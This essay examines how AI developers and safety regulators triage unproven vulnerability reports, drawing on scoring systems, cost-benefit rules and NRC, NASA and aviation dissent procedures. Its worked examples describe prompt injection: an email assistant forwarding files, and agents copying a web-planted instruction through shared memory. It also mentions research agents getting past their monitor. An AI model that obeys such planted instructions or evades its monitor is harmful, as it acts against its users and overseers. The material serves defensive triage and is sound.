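In CISA's tree, a public demonstration would not change the decision about this flaw, but an attack would. A flaw with no public demonstration can reach "Attend" only if an attacker can automate the attack and the effect on the public is high, and it can never reach "Act." These rules make sense for an agency telling thousands of organisations what to patch today, but they are less useful to the company that makes the assistant, which could remove the flaw before any attack.

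CVSS and CISA's decision tree count only public demonstrations, so a private one doesn't change any entry in the table. When a report first arrives in confidence, both methods therefore treat a working attack the same as an argument without one. Bug bounty rules do distinguish between the two.

CISA's tree also has no "unknown" value. CISA tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and says this requires reliable historical evidence. Such evidence may not exist for a new kind of AI flaw.

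CERT/CC, which helped to develop SSVC, has a different tree for deciding whether to take on a report. One of the questions in it is whether the report is credible, and the possible outcomes are to decline the report, track it or coordinate a response. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* says that it declines reports that aren't credible. But the paper's example decision table has an exception for some reports that are already public. If the flaw affects several suppliers, would be extremely useful to attackers and threatens public safety, the result is "coordinate" even when the analyst doesn't find the report credible.

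### Scores proposed for AI

CVSS describes some AI failures poorly. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) found that version 3.1 has no native way to represent an attack that runs up a victim's computing bill or traps an agent in a loop, though version 4.0 is better suited to AI services. CVSS describes hazards even less well. The chatbot that confuses doses has no attacker, so questions about exploitation don't apply to it.

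OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that builds on CVSS 4.0. According to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, version 0.8, from March 2026, rates a flaw as more severe if the agent acts more independently, and also considers which tools the agent can use. The flaw in the email assistant would probably score higher than under CVSS because the assistant can forward files without asking.

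The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security company PointGuard AI, takes the opposite approach and emphasises "observed evidence over hypothetical worst-case outcomes." One of its five components is a scale from theoretical weakness to active exploitation. That component makes up 15% of the total score, so a flaw can lose at most 1.5 points out of 10 on it for being theoretical. The flaw may lose more elsewhere, because the index also counts harm the business has already suffered.

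These proposals measure the severity of an AI flaw more accurately, but a triage team also needs to know how likely the report is to be right. A simple improvement would be to bring back something like the old confidence value as a separate number next to the severity score.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

A company could instead compare the cost of investigating a report with what it expects to gain. It should investigate if

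p × (rL − F) > c.

Here p is the chance that the investigation confirms a flaw that would otherwise cause a loss L. A fix would cost F and prevent a share r of that loss, and the investigation costs c.

Take the engineer's warning that research agents could get past their monitor. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that she is right and a 50% chance that an investigation would confirm it if she is, so p is 0.5%. An escape would cost $50 million, a fix would avert 60% of that and cost $2 million, and the investigation would cost $20,000. The expected benefit is

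0.005 × (0.6 × $50 million − $2 million) = $140,000,

which is seven times the cost. The company should investigate as long as p is above about 0.07% ($20,000 ÷ $28 million), or one in 1,400.

If a real flaw might never cause harm, L should be the average loss, counting the cases with no loss as zero. Lowering p instead would be a mistake, because the company pays for the fix whether or not the flaw causes harm.

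The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. If users would suffer nine-tenths of the damage and the company ignores their losses, L falls to $5 million and the expected benefit to $5,000, so the company would close the same report. A regulator that wants companies to use this rule would have to make them count other people's losses.

When there isn't enough time for every worthwhile report, the team should start with those with the most benefit per reviewer hour. The figures below are invented, and an hour costs $200.

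| Report | p | rL − F | Hours | Expected benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration of a data leak | 60% | $160,000 | 5 | $19,200 |
| Argument that a medical chatbot will confuse doses | 2% | $3 million | 10 | $6,000 |
| Calculation that agents can get past a monitor | 0.5% | $28 million | 100 | $1,400 |
| Working demonstration of a nearly harmless jailbreak | 95% | $1,000 | 5 | $190 |

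The jailbreak is almost certainly real but not worth the reviewers' time. Ranking reports by hours per confirmed flaw, as in the figures for curl, would put it first, because that measure ignores how much damage each flaw would do.

### Claims of enormous losses

One objection is that a large enough L justifies investigating anything. If someone emails to say that a flaw will cause $10 trillion of damage, and a fix would avert 60% of it, a $20,000 investigation is worthwhile even if the chance of confirming the flaw is one in 300 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. However little the man believes the stranger, some reward is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

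A reporter can easily claim a larger loss. If claims of losses 1,000 times as large are 1,000 times less likely to be right, the expected benefit stays the same. CERT/CC's *Report Credibility* advises analysts to judge the flaw's existence separately from its claimed impact, but to be more sceptical when the claimed impact is more extreme. The company can also replace the reporter's estimate of the loss, L, with its own.

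A report should also explain how the flaw would cause the loss. Without a mechanism, the company has no reason to think that acting on the report is safer than ignoring it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) illustrates this point with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out.

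The rule in this example authorizes only $20,000 of work. Withdrawing the product would cost far more and need much stronger evidence.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that larger possible disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities. It says the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for it are "very far from tiny." It also compares AI with the Challenger launch, where the engineers had no large trials to draw on either. The point about probabilities is a good reply for AI risk as a whole, but a report about one company's monitor can still have a tiny chance of preventing a disaster, so analysts need to estimate p for each report.

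### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues express this as

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A).

X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance if it isn't.

In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks that one such report in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that if this report has one, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure.

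An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospitals, where mistakes can kill, get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. These rates come from other kinds of work, but they make it hard to believe that any risk calculation has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong.

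The formula applies to both sides of a dispute over a theoretical report. The researcher's figure for the email assistant is 63%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument is sound, because the failure rate may have changed or the attempts may not be independent. If it is unsound, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 2% chance of success. The overall chance is

0.63 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7 ≈ 20%.

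Now suppose the company answers that a new filter cuts the chance to one in a million. If there is a 95% chance that its argument is sound, and the risk would otherwise remain at 20%, the overall chance is

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1%.

Allowing for doubt about the arguments cuts the researcher's estimate to a third but multiplies the company's by 10,000. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% chance that the company is wrong about its filter, so improving the filter's claimed performance would barely reduce the risk. A separate protection, such as limiting which addresses the assistant can write to, would help more. If that limit has an independent 10% chance of failing, the overall risk falls to about 0.1%.

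### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists faced an extreme version of this problem in 1942. Edward Teller, who was helping to design an atomic bomb, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to undergo nuclear fusion, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. Nobody could test the idea safely. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would not happen, and the United States continued developing the bomb.

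Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosions. They compared the energy the fusion reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were larger at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

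A later test showed why such caution was reasonable. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory but left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. The atmosphere calculation was less exposed to this kind of mistake because the physicists who did it deliberately overestimated the danger, so only an error larger than their margin would have changed the conclusion.

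### The safety reviews of particle colliders

Particle colliders smash atoms or parts of atoms together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that it might create "strange matter," a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar or stronger collisions all the time without having destroyed the Moon or the stars. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year.

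That analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far greater than the reported risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that the Earth's survival showed such collisions to be safe. Even if the collisions often destroyed planets, any surviving observers would live on a planet that had been lucky, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

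Critics of the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva worried mainly about black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered them in 2008 with three arguments:

- Any black hole the collider made should evaporate at once.
- One that didn't evaporate should keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth, which still exists.
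- If black holes could be both stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, but they thought more work was necessary. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of disaster could be no more than about one in 6.5 million. If one safety argument of this quality in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the chance of disaster when an argument is flawed could be no more than about 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified a figure that low.

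*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar criticism from a legal point of view. It reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, and argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much larger than the estimated probability.

The weak point in this criticism is P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. When a safety argument fails, the estimate of the risk returns to what a reasonable person would have believed without it. For the collider, a disaster would still require several unproven kinds of physics, so 0.15% may be far too high. For the email assistant, the figure was 20% because people have seen prompt injection work on many products. The formula therefore gives much stronger reason to doubt an AI company's reassurance about a known kind of weakness than to fear a collider.

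### How well people estimate small chances

Experts have a mixed record with small probabilities. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

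Nobody can check estimates this way for events that have never happened. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months and were paid to persuade each other, but their estimates barely moved closer.

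A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't prove that a forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a forecaster correctly gives 1,000 independent events a 0.1% chance each, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. Researchers can test the small probabilities EPSS produces because it covers hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities and gets new data every day. No AI company has that many comparable theoretical reports with known outcomes.

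The investigation rule can still be useful when p is unreliable, because the company only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point. For the report about research agents, that point is 0.07%. Two reviewers who estimate p at 0.4% and 3% disagree by a factor of more than seven, but both should vote to investigate.

If the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the company should use their average, weighted by how much it trusts each one. Suppose three equally trusted reviewers estimate p at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The average is 0.37% and the expected benefit is about $104,000, so the investigation is worthwhile even though one reviewer thinks it would waste money. The highest estimate has the most influence on the average, so the team should check that one most carefully.

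A company needs a long record of its own investigations before it can discount a report because similar ones have never turned out to be right. If it has thoroughly investigated 100 such reports and confirmed none, the true share that are right could still be as high as 3%. To be 95% confident that the share is below 0.07%, it would need about 4,200 investigations without a confirmed flaw, not counting reports it closed unread.

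## Procedures for handling speculative reports

When a company closes a report, it may have found that the claim is false, or it may have stopped investigating before finding out. If it marks both cases "closed," nobody can use its records to learn how often such reports are right. The NRC, NASA and US aviation all have procedures for unproven warnings, and each procedure has known failures.

| | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
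|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior manager, after a panel reports | The next level of management | Nobody, because analysts only pass on warnings |
| Time limit | Goal of 135 business days, cut in 2026 to 11–21 | "Timely," with no fixed number of days | First reading within three working days |
| Appeal | To the agency's top official or the Commission | As far as NASA's Administrator | None |
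| Numbers | 28 from 2004 to 2014 | No performance measure except staff surveys | More than two million since 1976 |

### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

An employee or contractor of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. In its directive on the process, the NRC (2023) asks them to describe the disagreement, its importance for safety, and what could happen if the agency keeps its position, but doesn't ask them to demonstrate the problem.

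A programme manager screens the opinion within about ten business days. A panel, normally of three people, then works with the submitter to agree on a written summary of the issues, and investigates them. The submitter can suggest names for one of the three places. Panel members should have no authority over the submitter and, where possible, no part in the disputed position. The submitter's qualifications and possible motives "should not be a factor in the review," which makes readers less likely to reject the argument because they dislike its author.

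The head of the office that issued the disputed document usually makes the final decision and isn't bound by the panel's conclusions, which is the main weakness in the design. The decision must come with written reasons that an independent reader can follow. Employees can appeal it, but contractors can't. The NRC won't consider an issue from the same person again without "significant new information."

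Panels sometimes side with the submitter. One case concerned an illegal waste shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington state. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel "could not understand the rationale" for accepting the plant's review of how far its problems extended, and upheld that part of the complaint.

People who used the process give conflicting accounts of it. The NRC (2014) surveyed only the 12 submitters who still worked there. Of the nine who replied, seven said that the agency had fully considered their views. In another survey that year, only 32% of staff who had objected formally said the same, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Across the whole agency, 18% of staff worried that filing an opinion could hurt their careers and 46%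 were unsure. Lochbaum's *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) adds that only 68% of staff in 2015 felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation.

The process has also been slow. The NRC often missed its goals of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, which add up to about ten months. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about this process and a related one for objections to draft documents. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to check the others.

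In March 2026 the NRC cut its goal to between 11 and 21 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now rank each case by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, and work on nothing else until they finish. Congress had asked for effort in proportion to safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended "off-ramps," or ways to end a case early. The evidence for the new timetable is thin, because the NRC tried it on only two objections to drafts, which took an average of 7.5 business days instead of the usual 59. A panel would probably need more than 21 business days to settle a dispute like the one over Oconee's flood barrier.

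### Formal dissent and technical authority at NASA

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing. Engineers who feared serious damage asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. As in the dispute over Challenger's seals, the engineers couldn't prove the danger, and here managers also controlled whether they could check for it.

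The accident board recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain that NASA first proposed a system of "warrant holders," inspired by a US Navy submarine safety programme, and later moved to a simpler system. Engineers, safety staff and health specialists now form a separately funded chain of authority parallel to that of the project managers. At NASA's Goddard centre, a project's lead systems engineer is also its first technical authority, so someone who works on the project can still be independent of its managers.

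Anyone at NASA who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then jointly present them to the next level of management. The dissenter can keep appealing, and a manager who rejects the dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why. The NASA (2023) governance handbook requires a dissent to have a "clear and sound rationale," so an argument or calculation can be enough to support one.

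NASA's formal dissent process starts only after somebody has made a decision. In 2024 the agency spent weeks considering whether two astronauts should return from the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner, whose thrusters had malfunctioned. When asked about rumours of formal dissents, officials said there was nothing to dissent from because they had not yet reached a position, according to The Space Review. An engineer who worries about a danger that no manager has considered also has no decision to dissent from.

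NASA brought Starliner back without its astronauts, who returned safely in another spacecraft. But in February 2026 NASA published an investigation that blamed leadership failures and "cultural breakdowns" as well as faulty hardware. Witnesses described yelling in meetings and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* adds that overlapping roles had left it unclear who had the authority to decide. Staff who don't know who has that authority can make little use of a right of appeal.

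### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA.

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to describe their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA can't punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

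At least two analysts read each report, and they combine reports of the same event into one record. If they see a hazard, they alert the FAA or another organisation that can act, without having to confirm the hazard first. Reports may describe a dangerous situation as well as an event, so someone can report a confusing chart that no one has misread yet.

The system can't order a repair, and its voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018, one captain filed a report calling the plane's flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient." The report went into the public database, but airlines kept flying the model until the second crash four months later.

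POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, which compares US agencies' dissent channels, distinguishes channels that inform leaders of a view from channels that reach a conclusion about it. Aviation has the first kind and the NRC has the second. An AI company needs both because it cannot convene a panel for every report but must eventually decide whether the serious ones are right.

### What AI developers have

OpenAI made the most recent change in November 2026, when *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company also requires reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

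Safety cases could help people who submit theoretical reports, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company. Someone challenging it only has to show that one of its assumptions is doubtful. They have to know the assumptions to do this, so OpenAI would need to share them with its staff and some outsiders.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its risk assessments to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, employees can report incidents, though perhaps not warnings, under a standard response plan.

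Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of the policy, and a route to the board for reports about the officer in charge. This channel would be less useful to an employee who thinks that the company is following the policy but that the policy is inadequate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a review of the safety case before a model that reaches certain dangerous abilities is released, and also for some large internal uses.

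Most of the response times that developers must meet or have promised do not limit how long they can take to decide whether a warning is correct. Examples include the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires and OpenAI's targets for publishing misbehaviour.

### An assembled procedure

A company could combine parts of these systems into seven steps.

1. Record the evidence level, from argument to attack, separately from the severity. MITRE's maturity labels and the confidence value that FIRST dropped from CVSS are the closest precedents. Nobody has tested whether this record leads to better decisions about AI.
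2. Ask the reporter for a mechanism and for an observation that would refute the claim. NASA and the NRC both require reasons, but the refuting observation comes from ordinary scientific practice and is untested here. Staff should help a reporter who understands the danger but doesn't know how to design a test.
3. Group reports that share a mechanism. Aviation analysts group reports of the same event, and the NRC now checks for repeated issues. Aviation's long experience shows that grouping is practical with large numbers, but not that it catches more hazards.
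4. Spend a fixed, small budget on a first test, such as eight hours per mechanism. The NRC matches its effort to the importance of the issue, but a fixed first budget is new and untested. After that, the company uses the investigation rule from the previous section.
5. Let someone outside the product team decide, with money that the product team doesn't control. NASA's technical authority and the NRC's panels supply the model. Starliner shows that this arrangement can fail when leaders dismiss disagreement.
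6. Give written reasons and one of three verdicts: confirmed, refuted or not shown. The team may write "refuted" only if it has seen the observation from step 2. The NRC requires reasons and CERT/CC recommends them. Most NRC submitters who answered the survey felt fairly treated, but nine people are too few to prove much.
7. For every report marked "not shown," name the observation that would reopen it. The NRC's requirement of "significant new information" is a vaguer version. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two members of Congress asked the NRC for something more exact, namely what results would make it restore a safety rule it had dropped. A company could check its list of reopening conditions at each release review.

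A large number of AI-generated reports would strain this procedure less than it would strain a procedure that examines every report in full. The team in the earlier example received 80 reports a week without a proof of concept, and full examinations would have taken 400 hours. If checking each report for a mechanism takes five minutes, the team spends about seven hours. If half have a usable mechanism and five distinct mechanisms among them are new, the first tests take another 40 hours, for a total of 47. Reports that repeat an old idea take only minutes, but if every generated report contained a new and plausible idea, the team would still need a queue.

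If the team groups similar reports, it could dismiss many correct ones because of a single poor test. It should therefore test the strongest version of the claim in each group, and let any of the reporters object to the test before running it.

Reporters who exaggerate the possible damage won't get a larger first budget. A company can cheat too, for example by choosing a test that is bound to find nothing or by marking every awkward report "not shown." Writing down in advance the test and the observation that would refute the report makes this easier to catch.

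Catching mishandled reports is partly the regulator's job. The regulator can inspect a random sample of a company's records rather than examine every report, hear appeals about serious dangers, and order a test when only the company has the system, as was the case with the hull of OceanGate's submersible. It could also pay a separate body that cannot punish developers to collect warnings from all of them, as the FAA pays NASA to collect aviation safety reports. That body would notice when three companies had each closed a report about the same mechanism. It could receive the reports through FLARE-AI's common form.

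### One report from start to finish

Suppose a company's agents share a memory store where each agent can leave notes for the others. A researcher describes an attack she has not demonstrated, in which a malicious web page could make one agent save a harmful instruction as a note. Other agents would then read the note, follow the instruction and copy it into their own notes.

| Working day | Step | Hours | Result |
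|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the report and ask for a prediction | 0.5 | Level 1, then level 2 after her reply |
| 3 | Look for related reports | 0.5 | Grouped with two others about agents trusting saved text |
| 4–5 | First test | 8 | 2 copies in 60 readings |
| 6 | First decision | 3 | Copying confirmed on a test system, continued spread not shown |
| 7–10 | Second test | 16 | 18 copies in 600 readings |
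| 12 | Final decision and written reasons | 2 | Fix the copying, set conditions for reopening the question of spread |

The company tells the researcher that about 20 agents read each note before the store deletes it. She replies with a calculation. If k agents read each note and each has a probability q of copying the instruction, one note leads on average to

R = k × q

new ones. The instruction can keep spreading if R is above 1, which for 20 readers means that q is above 5%. A copying rate clearly below 5% would refute this part of her claim.

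For the first test, an engineer builds an isolated copy of the memory store and plants a harmless instruction to end every note with a certain word. An attacker would learn little if the results leaked. Two of 60 agents (3.3%) copy the instruction, so the best estimate of R is 0.67. But the sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 11.5%, and R from 0.08 to 2.3. The test confirmed that agents can pass on an instruction, but it didn't settle whether the instruction would keep spreading.

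The head of a separate safety office decides that the store will delete each note after eight readers, which keeps R below 1 even at the highest plausible rate (8 × 0.115 = 0.92). The agents become slightly less useful, but the product stays on sale. She also approves a second test, using the investigation rule.

In that test, 18 of 600 agents (3%) copy the instruction. The plausible range is about 1.8% to 4.7%, so R would be below 1 even with 20 readers. The instruction would eventually die out, but it could do harm first. One planted note would lead on average to 1 / (1 − R) notes, counting the original, which is 2.5 at the best estimate and about 17 at the top of the range.

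The company therefore has a real flaw to fix, though the worst version of the claim did not hold for the wording it tested. An attacker could write a more persuasive instruction, so the final verdict on spread is "not shown." The engineers will mark notes from web pages as untrusted, and the limit of eight readers will stay in place until the engineers finish.

The office will reopen the question if any of these things happens:

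- The company changes the model that runs the agents.
- It wants more than 21 agents to read each note, since 22 × 0.047 is above 1.
- Someone finds an instruction that agents copy more than 5% of the time.

The whole case takes 30 hours, or $6,000 at $200 an hour. The researcher gets the copying rates, the reasons and the conditions for reopening the case. If she had supplied a persuasive harmful instruction, the company would keep it in a restricted file, as the NRC does with records of open cases. The regulator could inspect it there.

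### Measuring false dismissals

The company still needs to know how often it closes reports that are correct, which it can't learn by counting reports. Harrison notes that the number of differing opinions at the NRC can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it is a poor measure of whether the process works.

A company can instead re-examine a random sample. Suppose it closes 1,000 reports in a year as refuted or not shown. Analysts who didn't handle them the first time choose 100 at random and spend five hours on each. If three describe real flaws, the best estimate is that 30 of the 1,000 do, with a plausible range of about six to 85. The work takes 500 hours, which a small company might spread over several years.

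This method estimates what share of closed reports were correct. To estimate how often it closes correct reports, the company can test its analysts with reports of flaws it has already confirmed and fixed. For example, it could take 40 such reports, remove the demonstrations, rewrite them as arguments, and send them through triage without telling the analysts. The analysts must be able to test the old versions of the product, since the flaws no longer exist in the current one. If they close ten of the 40 reports, the estimated rate of false dismissal is 25%, with a plausible range from 13% to 41%.

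Both methods probably give figures that are too low, because the second examination can miss the same flaws as the first, and the planted reports describe flaws that somebody once managed to demonstrate. The company should also keep a separate count of the planted reports that its analysts mark "not shown." It can then create the conditions that are supposed to reopen those reports and check whether anybody reopens them.
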